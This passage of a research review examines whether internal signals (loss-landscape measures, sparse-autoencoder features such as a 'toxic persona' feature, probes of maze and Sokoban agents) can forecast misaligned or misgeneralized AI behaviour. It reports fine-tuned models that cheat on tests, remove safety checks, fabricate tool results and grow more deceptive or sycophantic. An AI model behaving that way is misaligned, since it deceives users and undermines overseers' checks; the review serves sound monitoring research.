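and the solution with the lower F is more probable. If the losses are equal, a difference of 1 in the LLC multiplies the odds by about n, so with 10,000 examples the simpler solution is about 10,000 times as likely. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which may not follow Bayesian odds. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat the question of when training moves between solutions as separate from which one the theory prefers.

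In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested whether the LLC could be used to choose between two rules. They trained transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get a perfect score by checking the nesting or just counting. The omitted strings reveal which rule it learned, since a network that counts accepts them and one that checks nesting rejects them.

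Wang and Murfet took networks that had already learned one rule or the other and estimated how each training example affected the LLC of each kind of solution. They then wrote extra strings meant to raise the LLC of one rule, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With strings meant to raise the LLC of nesting | 0.004 |
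| With strings meant to raise the LLC of counting | 0.497 |

Both changes had the effect the researchers predicted. The first set of strings eliminated nesting networks. It raised the LLC of the nesting solution but hardly changed that of the counting solution. The second set worked for a different reason than they intended. It lowered the LLC of both solutions, but more for nesting.

This is unusually direct evidence that a measurement inside a network can help control what later networks do out of distribution, because both rules give the same label to every added string. But Wang and Murfet already knew the two rules and used the omitted strings to sort their original networks. Applying the method to a language model's goals would first require models known to have each goal.

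### The "toxic persona" feature

The leading candidate for a warning sign in language models is a single internal feature. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the original pretrained model's activations on text.

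1. Run both models on 44 prompts that can bring out misaligned answers, and calculate how much each feature's average activation rose.
2. Rank the features by this increase and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each one. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations should cause misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's should reduce it.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly to work out what they represent.

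Ten features had strong effects in both directions when steering was kept weak enough that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The strongest, named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Several of the others concern sarcasm.

In the team's main comparison, the increase in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The researchers had ranked the features by their average increase in nine of the misaligned models, which makes this result less impressive. The steering tests are stronger evidence because they show that activity along this feature's direction can produce the misbehavior.

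Two results suggest that the feature could give early warning. In the first, the team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad data. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

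"Early" here means at a lower proportion of bad data, not earlier in a training run. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the experiment doesn't show that the 5% model would have become misaligned with more training on the same mixture. The rise is good evidence that something is wrong with the data, but weaker evidence about what the model trained on it will do.

In the second, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheats on its tests. The model again scored 0% for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest code. This was a correct warning of a problem that the main test missed. In other behavioral tests, the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it did not have, remove safety checks and invent facts. The feature probably did not cause all of these behaviors, because steering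 with it did not increase the false claims about tools.

The toxic persona feature was also not very active in some incoherent models that gave misaligned answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written code and answers, including harmless ones, sometimes made it incoherent, and some of its answers then counted as misaligned. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, which is plausible, but a monitor that tracked only this feature would probably have missed it.

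It is less clear whether anyone could have found the feature without already knowing about the misalignment. When the researchers replaced the 44 prompts with the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that rose most. Someone reading descriptions of those 100 might have become suspicious. But the team needed a known misbehavior to measure before they could establish which features caused it. They also describe their case as relatively easy, with a short fine-tuning run and a failure that was already known and easy to grade.

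### Finding features by their effect on an answer

A feature can rise during fine-tuning without affecting the behavior of interest. In a follow-up, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. For a feature with direction d, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

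δ = −(g·d)·((a − ā)·d),

where a is the activation there, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to a. The formula approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to its average level. If g·d = −0.5 and the feature is 2 units above average, δ = 1, so the answer's log-probability would fall by about 1 and its probability to about 37% of what it was. The approximation is poor if the gradient changes much over that range.

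The researchers collected 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt, and ranked the features by their difference in attribution. More of the top 100 features could steer a model toward or away from misalignment than when they ranked features by increase in activation. The result was similar for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature, which they call "provocative", ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

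Attribution is better suited to diagnosis than to warning. It needs only one model, but that model must already produce the bad answers. A developer could monitor the provocative feature in later training runs. This is worth trying because the feature plays a role in two different problems, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not test whether its activation rises before either problem appears.

### Signals that did not repeat

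*An Emergent Mirage*, by Rao and colleagues, gives reasons for caution. Rao's team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Turner and colleagues had earlier reported a sudden change in the direction in which an adapter's weights were moving, at about the point where misalignment emerged.

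To look for such turns, Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's weights v at step t with those five steps before and after, using

cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t).

This measure is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they double back. In the first round of training, it spiked once, near step 200, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds, it had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient size did not track misbehavior either. It was generally lower during training on safe advice, but its one early spike, also near step 200, appeared to be spurious.

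These results are evidence against two general measures of how weights change, but they do not refute the toxic persona result, because the team used only one model and did not examine sparse-autoencoder features.

The difference in answer length, which made the model's recovery on safe advice look almost immediate, may matter more for warning signs in general. The original safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after training on them the model barely responded to more risky advice. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, it could become misaligned again. Anyone timing an internal signal against the first results would have compared it with a behavioral change that depended largely on answer length, so a feature that merely responded to length could have looked like a predictor of alignment.

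Wang and colleagues had also reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a model trained on insecure code. Matching the lengths of the answers would show whether that result has the same explanation.

### Early compared with which test?

An internal measure's lead time over a behavioral test depends on how soon the test can detect a problem. A small test can miss rare misbehavior, and more samples do not help if the questions are about the wrong behavior. Rao's team, for example, asked just eight questions, 50 times each.

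The EMERGE benchmark, from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, shows that the usual questions often miss behavior that has changed. It measures eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with 3,202 test items. Its creators fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and also gave all 104 resulting models the usual eight questions about emergent misalignment. They express each change in behavior as

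Δ = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before),

which is the share of the remaining room for misbehavior that fine-tuning used up. If a model was deceptive in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and Δ is 0.31, the rate afterward is 65.5%.

Averaged across the eight models, training on two of the datasets gave a score of 0.00 on the eight usual questions but clearly changed behavior elsewhere. Insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18, and bad mathematics raised deception by 0.31. Anyone using only the eight questions would have mistaken a rise in an internal feature of those models for an early warning, when the behavior had already changed.

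Scores on the usual eight questions still indicate how much a model changed overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across behaviors, but they are less informative about which behaviors changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

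The cheating version of GPT-4o fits the same pattern. Its toxic persona feature rose while the main test was at 0%, but tests for deception and sabotage found problems in the same finished model. No one has yet made this comparison for the 5% mixtures. Wang and colleagues scored those models on 44 prompts, and EMERGE does not measure internal features. Running a test as broad as EMERGE on checkpoints from a 5% run, and recording the feature at each one, would show whether the feature rises before the test detects harm. If both happened at the same time, the feature would give no earlier warning than the test. If the feature rose first and harm followed later in the same run, the feature would have given advance warning, but runs on clean data would still be needed to show how often it raises false alarms.

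## Reading the goals of a trained agent from its internals

Once training ends, a forecaster can look for the agent's goal inside the network. A few research teams have done this with agents small enough to examine closely. Some found activations that correspond to a destination or a plan, and changed the agent's route by altering them. Such a result can explain choices the researchers had already seen, but it helps a forecaster only if they can also use it to predict what the agent will do in an untested situation.

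### A maze agent with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent, also trained 15 networks to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

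These mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner usually separate at a single "decision square". Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. They fitted logistic regressions to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, using only measurements of the maze.

| Forecast | Accuracy on held-out mazes |
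|---|---|
| Always "cheese" | 71.4% |
| Best single measurement | 77.5% |
| Three measurements | 82.4% |
| Six measurements | 84.1% |

The three measurements were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps between those two squares. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of them was larger. The cheese's distance to the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. Mini and colleagues preferred the three-variable model because its coefficients kept the same signs however they divided the data, but a forecaster who only wants accuracy would do better to use all six measurements.

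This forecast is purely behavioral. It also required observing the agent in thousands of mazes with the cheese out of its usual place, and the training record could not have supplied those observations.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Each layer of a convolutional network consists of grids of activations, called channels, and each position in a channel corresponds to a part of the image. A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that were most active wherever the cheese was.

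To test whether the agent used the 11 channels, the researchers replaced their activations with values from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the move largely by carrying the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

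A second comparison was less favorable. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, replacing the selected channels' activations with those from a random maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26%. Using a maze with the cheese in the same position only reduced the change to 0.88%. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The researchers suggest that they may have selected channels that have an unusually large effect on the agent's moves in general. The average also includes many corridor squares where the cheese's position probably makes little difference, so the result at decision squares is more relevant.

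Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent. When they set one activation in one of the channels to a high value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct route. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At 0.695 per step, the chance of walking ten steps straight to the target is about 2.6%. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better, which suggests that the network also finds cheese in ways the researchers did not identify.

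In two further experiments, a vector changed the agent's behavior when added or when subtracted, but not both. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Two of the four interventions therefore contradicted the prediction that adding a vector strengthens a goal and subtracting it weakens the goal.

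### Why knowing the location is not enough

An agent whose activations track the cheese does not necessarily pursue it. In the toy wall network from earlier, a probe could recover the coin's position perfectly from a hidden unit that tracks it, but the agent would still go to the wall whenever the coin and the wall were in opposite directions. The same probe method would work equally well on the coin network, which goes to the coin.

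An agent also needs to locate things it avoids, such as lava, and obstacles it must get around. In the maze experiment, Mini and colleagues steered the agent by putting a location signal in its activations. Even with that signal present, the agent sometimes ignored the marked position, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To predict the agent's choice, a forecaster has to know how strongly the cheese attracts the agent relative to the corner, and how this varies between mazes. The regression gives a rough answer, since the cheese attracts the agent less when it is farther away. Identifying the 11 channels doesn't provide this information, although their activations might contain it.

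### A contest for the maze network

Mini and colleagues did not test whether the 11 channels predict the agent's choices better than the maze measurements do. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Two forecasters, both given the maze layout and the same record of earlier runs, would predict whether the agent will reach the cheese while it is still on its starting square.

The first forecaster would use the six measurements and a small network trained on pictures of the mazes. The agent computes its activations from these pictures, so if the first forecaster lacked them, the activations could improve the forecasts just by supplying layout details that the six measurements leave out. The second forecaster would use all of this plus the activations of the 11 channels on the starting square. Both would then fix their methods and make forecasts for a new kind of maze, such as mazes larger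 than any in the record. As a control, the second forecaster would repeat this with 11 random channels from the same layer. If those helped just as much, the improvement would not come from tracking the cheese.

The test would need many mazes. Mini and colleagues held out a fifth of theirs at a time, or about 1,050. With that many, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two forecasters maze by maze would reduce this noise.

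The forecaster using the network's internals should not see activations from the decision square. The network is already computing the move to be predicted there, so reading its last layers would amount to running it. The contest would test whether an account of the internals adds anything to predictions from behavior. It would do so in a case where the answer is easy to check, before anyone relies on such an account in cases where they cannot run the agent first.

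### What a CoinRun network responds to

Some internal findings lead to correct predictions about a network that nobody has run yet. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues examined a network trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the image raises or lowers one of the network's outputs, in this case its estimate of future reward. They found features that responded to objects including coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

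They then edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. If they had identified the right feature, the edited agent should hit buzzsaws more often and otherwise play as before. Over 10,000 levels, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures hardly changed. But the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. As with the maze network, the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

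The coin is a less encouraging case. On ordinary levels, attribution showed that seeing the coin raised the network's estimate of future reward, so a forecaster could easily have expected the agent to seek coins. Langosco and colleagues later ran the same network with the coin in other places, and the agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. In attributions on these new levels, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate.

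Applying the tools to a few altered levels would have given a warning, but watching the agent play those levels would have given the same one. In the original work, the estimate once rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin. This single mistake is weak evidence that the feature responds to a coin beside a wall rather than to coins in general.

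Hilton and colleagues propose that features become interpretable at a given level of detail only if training is varied enough at that level. When they trained a network on just 100 game levels, its features were much harder to interpret. If they are right, interpretation will tend to work worst for whatever stayed constant in training. That is a problem for forecasting goals, because goal misgeneralization typically involves something that never varied, like the coin's position beside the wall.

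### Plans inside Sokoban agents

A forecaster might be able to read an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, if the agent plans ahead. Most research on this uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers usually study DRC, a type of recurrent network (one that carries activations from one step to the next) that learns by trial and error without a built-in model of the game.

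Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a DRC agent's activations for each square of the grid. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. On new levels, these probes did far better than similar probes given only the picture of the level. This shows that the network represents its future moves, but the baseline was easy to beat because a linear probe given only one square or a 3 × 3 patch cannot compute a route across the grid.

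The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They used the probes' directions to alter the agent's activations, aiming to make the long route its plan. In the layer where this worked best, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels when the route was its own and 80.6% when it was a box's. With random directions of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

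Internal evidence also helped explain why the agent often makes a few apparently useless moves before starting on the puzzle, even though it loses 0.1 points per step. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) attributes these moves to the agent gaining time for more computation, which improves its plan. The habit was already visible in the agent's behavior, so the internal evidence explained it but did not predict it.

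In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning algorithm from the weights. They found "path channels", each representing one direction of movement. High activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction from there. Some weights extend each path a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other.

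Editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using probes. Editing the channels that represent the agent's own path changed it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using probes. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

This account led to two predictions that went beyond the known behavior. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 grids, and it failed on a 16 × 16 level with a long zigzag route. If plans fade as they grow longer, strengthening the weights that extend them should help. Multiplying those weights by 1.2 let the agent solve that level and similar ones up to 25 × 25, and multiplying them by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level.

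The other prediction concerns which route the agent prefers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not record route length, even though every step reduces the agent's score. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a shorter path meet sooner. From this they worked out how to make it take the longer of two routes, and it did. This is the clearest case here of researchers using a mechanism to predict a choice that runs against the training reward. However, the prediction required a nearly complete account of a small network, and the researchers did not compare it with a behavioral forecaster's prediction.

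*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares predictions of an agent's moves in Sokoban made with and without access to its internals. One predictor received the current board and the agent's current move, and another also received the agent's internal computations. Each was trained to predict the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, an agent that explicitly searches through possible futures, access to the search raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. For DRC and a simpler agent that does not seem to plan, access to the hidden activations improved accuracy only moderately.

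Much of the gain for MuZero came from its design. Its plan is already a list of moves, so nobody had to interpret activations. The DRC result is closer to what a forecaster faces with an ordinary network. With the DRC, Chung and colleagues could not tell whether the activations contained a plan or just a more convenient description of the board.

In a third approach, they learned a model of the game and let a copy of the agent continue playing in it. For DRC and the simpler agent, this gave better forecasts than reading MuZero's plans did for MuZero. This approach treats the agent as a black box, much like OpenAI's replay of real conversations. But when the researchers made the model inaccurate, simulation-based forecasts of the agent's moves generally worsened more than plan-based ones. Plans may therefore be most useful when the agent's surroundings are hard to simulate.

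In another test, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty tile blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The color had no effect on the game. Hidden activations did not improve these forecasts for DRC or the simpler agent, probably because neither had any reason to represent the blue tile. This could be a general weakness of internal evidence, since an agent may not represent the side effects that people most want to predict. All of these tests used new levels of a familiar kind, so they do not show whether hidden activations would still improve other forecasts if the levels changed systematically.

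### A policy short enough to read

A forecaster who could read an agent's whole policy would not need probes. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained agents whose policy is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules for choosing a move. One agent learned to consistently solve DistShift, a grid world in which it must walk around lava to reach a goal. The lava and the goal were in the same places in every training episode.

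The agent's rules showed that it had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and not to step into lava. It had no general rule for getting around lava or heading for the goal. Marton concluded that the agent had not learned the intended task. To check this, Marton moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. After retraining with the goal and lava in random places, it could solve the altered levels too.

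In this case the internal evidence came first and the forecast was right. But DistShift is designed to test for this kind of failure, and a forecaster who knew that the goal had never moved might have predicted a failure without reading any rules. Marton reports that neural-network policies fail in the same way. An agent that gets stuck has also lost its competence, so this is not clearly goal misgeneralization under the definition used here, although Marton calls it that.

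The tree's advantage is that its rules are the policy itself. A tree fitted to a trained neural network's behavior may leave out the rule that matters. Researchers can read the policy directly only when a small tree can perform the agent's task, which for now excludes anything like a language model.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioral tests and probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from completely open to mazes without loops. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

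About 87% of the model's moves were on a shortest path to the goal, and it made more mistakes on larger and denser grids. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was not relying on a habit such as "go right", which would have failed in a reflected grid.

The model was drawn to keys even when they were useless, and this attraction competed with its pursuit of the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key. The researchers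 suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. They found this attraction by watching the model's behavior, and their map probes could not have revealed it because the probes could label only the agent, the goal, walls, open squares and padding.

The probes were trained to recover the model's map of the grid from activations recorded just before it began to reason. A small neural network identified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids, it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The recovered maps were imprecise, but the best guesses for the agent's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

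Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves made sense on its own map, because a model that takes a wrong turn might still be pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of where it is. The table gives the results for four wall densities. A density of 1.0 means a maze without loops.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the recovered map | Mistakes that were optimal on the recovered map |
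|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the recovered map, and the map accounted for 57.9% of the mistakes. The model made the most mistakes in mazes, where the map explained the smallest share of them. The 57.9% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because some mistakes would look sensible on any slightly wrong map. Scoring the same moves against maps with random errors of similar size would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

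The true grid accounted for more of the model's moves than the recovered map did, a result that is more informative for forecasting. The researchers attribute the gap to their having reduced a blurry map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid, but the extra positions also made it easier for a move to count as optimal.

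Another probe was used to predict the next ten moves directly. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward. Its best accuracy for the first five moves together was 7.3%, well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, for an agent that usually takes the shortest route. Mazes without loops have only one shortest route, so the table implies that always predicting the next step along it would be right 66.6% of the time. This is about the same as the best probe's accuracy on first moves, even though these mazes are the hardest grids. The two figures cover different sets of moves, so they don't settle which forecast is better, but the shortest-route prediction is the baseline the probe would have to beat.

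Finally, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This worked only when they changed every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the move. Changing a single layer at the tokens that mark the start and end of messages had no effect, even though the map probes had decoded the goal's position from single layers at such tokens.

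## Predicting answers on unfamiliar inputs from known mechanisms

It is easier to check whether a network's answer is right than to establish which goal it is pursuing. Two studies from 2025 used tasks with checkable answers to test whether internal evidence can predict behavior after the inputs change. Huang and colleagues found that the most reliable predictors were features that help cause the network's answers. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that some internal patterns predicted behavior without helping to produce it. (Li, Dai and colleagues, who studied fine-tuning, are a different team.) The two findings need not conflict, because they answer different questions.

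### Locating a variable by swapping activations

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model. One of their tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A simple program for this task computes two intermediate values, P (whether the price is above the lower bound) and Q (whether it is below the upper bound), and answers "yes" if both are true.

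To find out where the model stores P, the researchers ran it on pairs of questions. Suppose the base question asks whether a $7 item costs between $8 and $12. P is false and Q is true, so the answer is "no". The source question asks whether a $7.50 item costs between $5 and $10, where both are true. If we copy only P from the source into the base, P and Q are both true in the base, and the model should answer "yes".

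This is the same kind of swap as in the toy coin network, except that nobody knows in advance which part of the activations to swap. A method called distributed alignment search learns this. If h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, the swap is

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base),

where the columns of R are a few perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. If h_base = (1, 4), h_source = (3, −2) and R picks out the second coordinate, then h_new = (1, −2). Training adjusts R, but not the model's weights, until the swaps produce the answers that the simple program implies. The share of swaps that do so is the interchange intervention accuracy.

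The researchers trained R on 10,000 pairs of questions that the model had answered correctly. They found both variables at the whole-number part of the item's price, with P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12. The model may also take a shortcut and answer "no" whenever P is false, without using Q.

### Judging an answer to a new question

Counterfactual simulation tests whether a variable from a new question still does its job when moved into familiar ones. The forecaster copies it into k questions that the model is known to answer correctly and calculates

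score = (1/k) · (number of swaps that give the answer the simple program implies).

Suppose the prices are now in lira and the model answers "yes", which implies that P is true. Copying P into eight dollar questions where P was false and Q was true should change all eight answers to "yes". If seven change, the score is 0.875. If only three do, the score is 0.375, and the original "yes" is suspect because the model probably did not compute a clear value for P. Using several familiar questions averages out the influence of everything else in the activations. With V for the variable, Y for the answer and B for the rest, the score estimates

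P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)].

Value probing avoids the swaps. A linear classifier learns, from correctly answered questions, to read the variable's value from the activations along R. Its score for a new question is the probability of the likeliest value,

score = max_v p(V = v | h).

If the classifier gives "P is true" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.97. A score of 0.55 means the activation lies near the boundary between the two values. A model that has clearly computed the wrong value still gets a high score.

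Neither method has to learn from wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare. But both must run the model on the new question, at least as far as the end of the prompt. They predict whether the model's answer is correct, not what the model will do in a situation where nobody has tested it yet. Such predictions are most useful when the right answer is unknown. Anyone can work out the right answer in PriceTag, so the task is only a test of the method.

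### Five tasks and ten shifts

The other tasks were to pick the name that appears only once in a sentence (IOI), name a city's country (RAVEL), answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from (UnlearnHP). For the last three, researchers know only part of the mechanism. In MMLU, for example, the variable covers only the position of the chosen option, not the knowledge of subjects such as law and algebra needed to choose it.

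Huang and colleagues tested two shifts per task, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy but left the rule for a correct answer the same. Most altered irrelevant details, such as the currency sign, the spelling or the wording of the prompt, though one replaced the names in IOI with Chinese names. "Out-of-distribution" here means unlike the questions used to locate the variable. Llama had probably seen many typos and foreign currencies in training.

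Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table compares it with two of those methods on seven of the shifts. Output confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer. The probe is a classifier trained to separate right from wrong answers using activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the best version of a method where the researchers tried several.

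| Task and shift | Output confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
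| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Choosing the better of the two earlier methods for each of these seven shifts would have given an average of 0.80, compared with 0.88 for counterfactual simulation. That is a demanding standard, because a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which to choose, but it shows that the earlier methods fail on different shifts. Some of the advantage on PriceTag comes from finding the "yes" or "no" in a long reply. When Huang and colleagues scored the swaps by token probabilities instead, counterfactual simulation got only 0.624 with the new currency, about the same as output confidence.

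Output confidence clearly outperformed the causal methods on the longer Harry Potter passages and slightly outperformed them on ordinary MMLU questions (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues think that confidence works well when a task allows only a few answers, and that causal methods do less well on MMLU because the known mechanism covers only a small part of the task.

One set of experiments varied the strength of the shift. The model saw two cities from the same country, each paired with that country, then had to name the country of a third city from somewhere else. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and output confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of output confidence fell to 0.74, but that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

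These results don't yet show that the causal role explains the difference, because counterfactual simulation and the last-token probe differ in several other ways. A better comparison is between two probes of the same kind, one trained on the causal variable and the other on the last token. This comparison is uninformative on MMLU and UnlearnHP, where the causal variable is at the last token. On the other three tasks, the causal probe did better on all six shifts, by 0.11 on average. In PriceTag, both probes scored 0.955 before the shift and differed only after it, as expected from the invariance argument.

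### 270 networks and two possible rules

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. As in Wang and Murfet's experiment, the training data were consistent with both a nesting rule and a counting rule. The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in their number of attention heads and weight decay. The researchers trained 15 networks for each combination, with different initial weights and data orders. All 270 classified new strings like those in training with at least 99% accuracy.

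The test used 1,000 strings like "())(", which are valid under the counting rule but not under the nesting rule. *Position* (2026) recommends testing any claimed mechanism with this kind of controlled shift, which preserves the mechanism but breaks competing shortcuts. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string and only three rejected them all. Most two-layer networks came close to following the nesting rule, while three-layer networks varied widely.

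Some one-layer networks instead accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabeled half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, when many one-layer networks seemed to pass through a phase of using it. It survived only in networks trained without weight decay. Like the dormant units in the altered coin network, it had no visible effect on familiar inputs but determined the output on others.

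To predict which rule a network had learned, Li and colleagues examined its attention on familiar strings only. The depth at any point in a string is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. For "())(" the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A properly nested string never has a negative depth. The researchers call an attention head hierarchical if, at the end of the string, it gives all negative-depth parentheses more attention than all the others, or gives them all less. It must do this on at least 80% of strings that contain both kinds.

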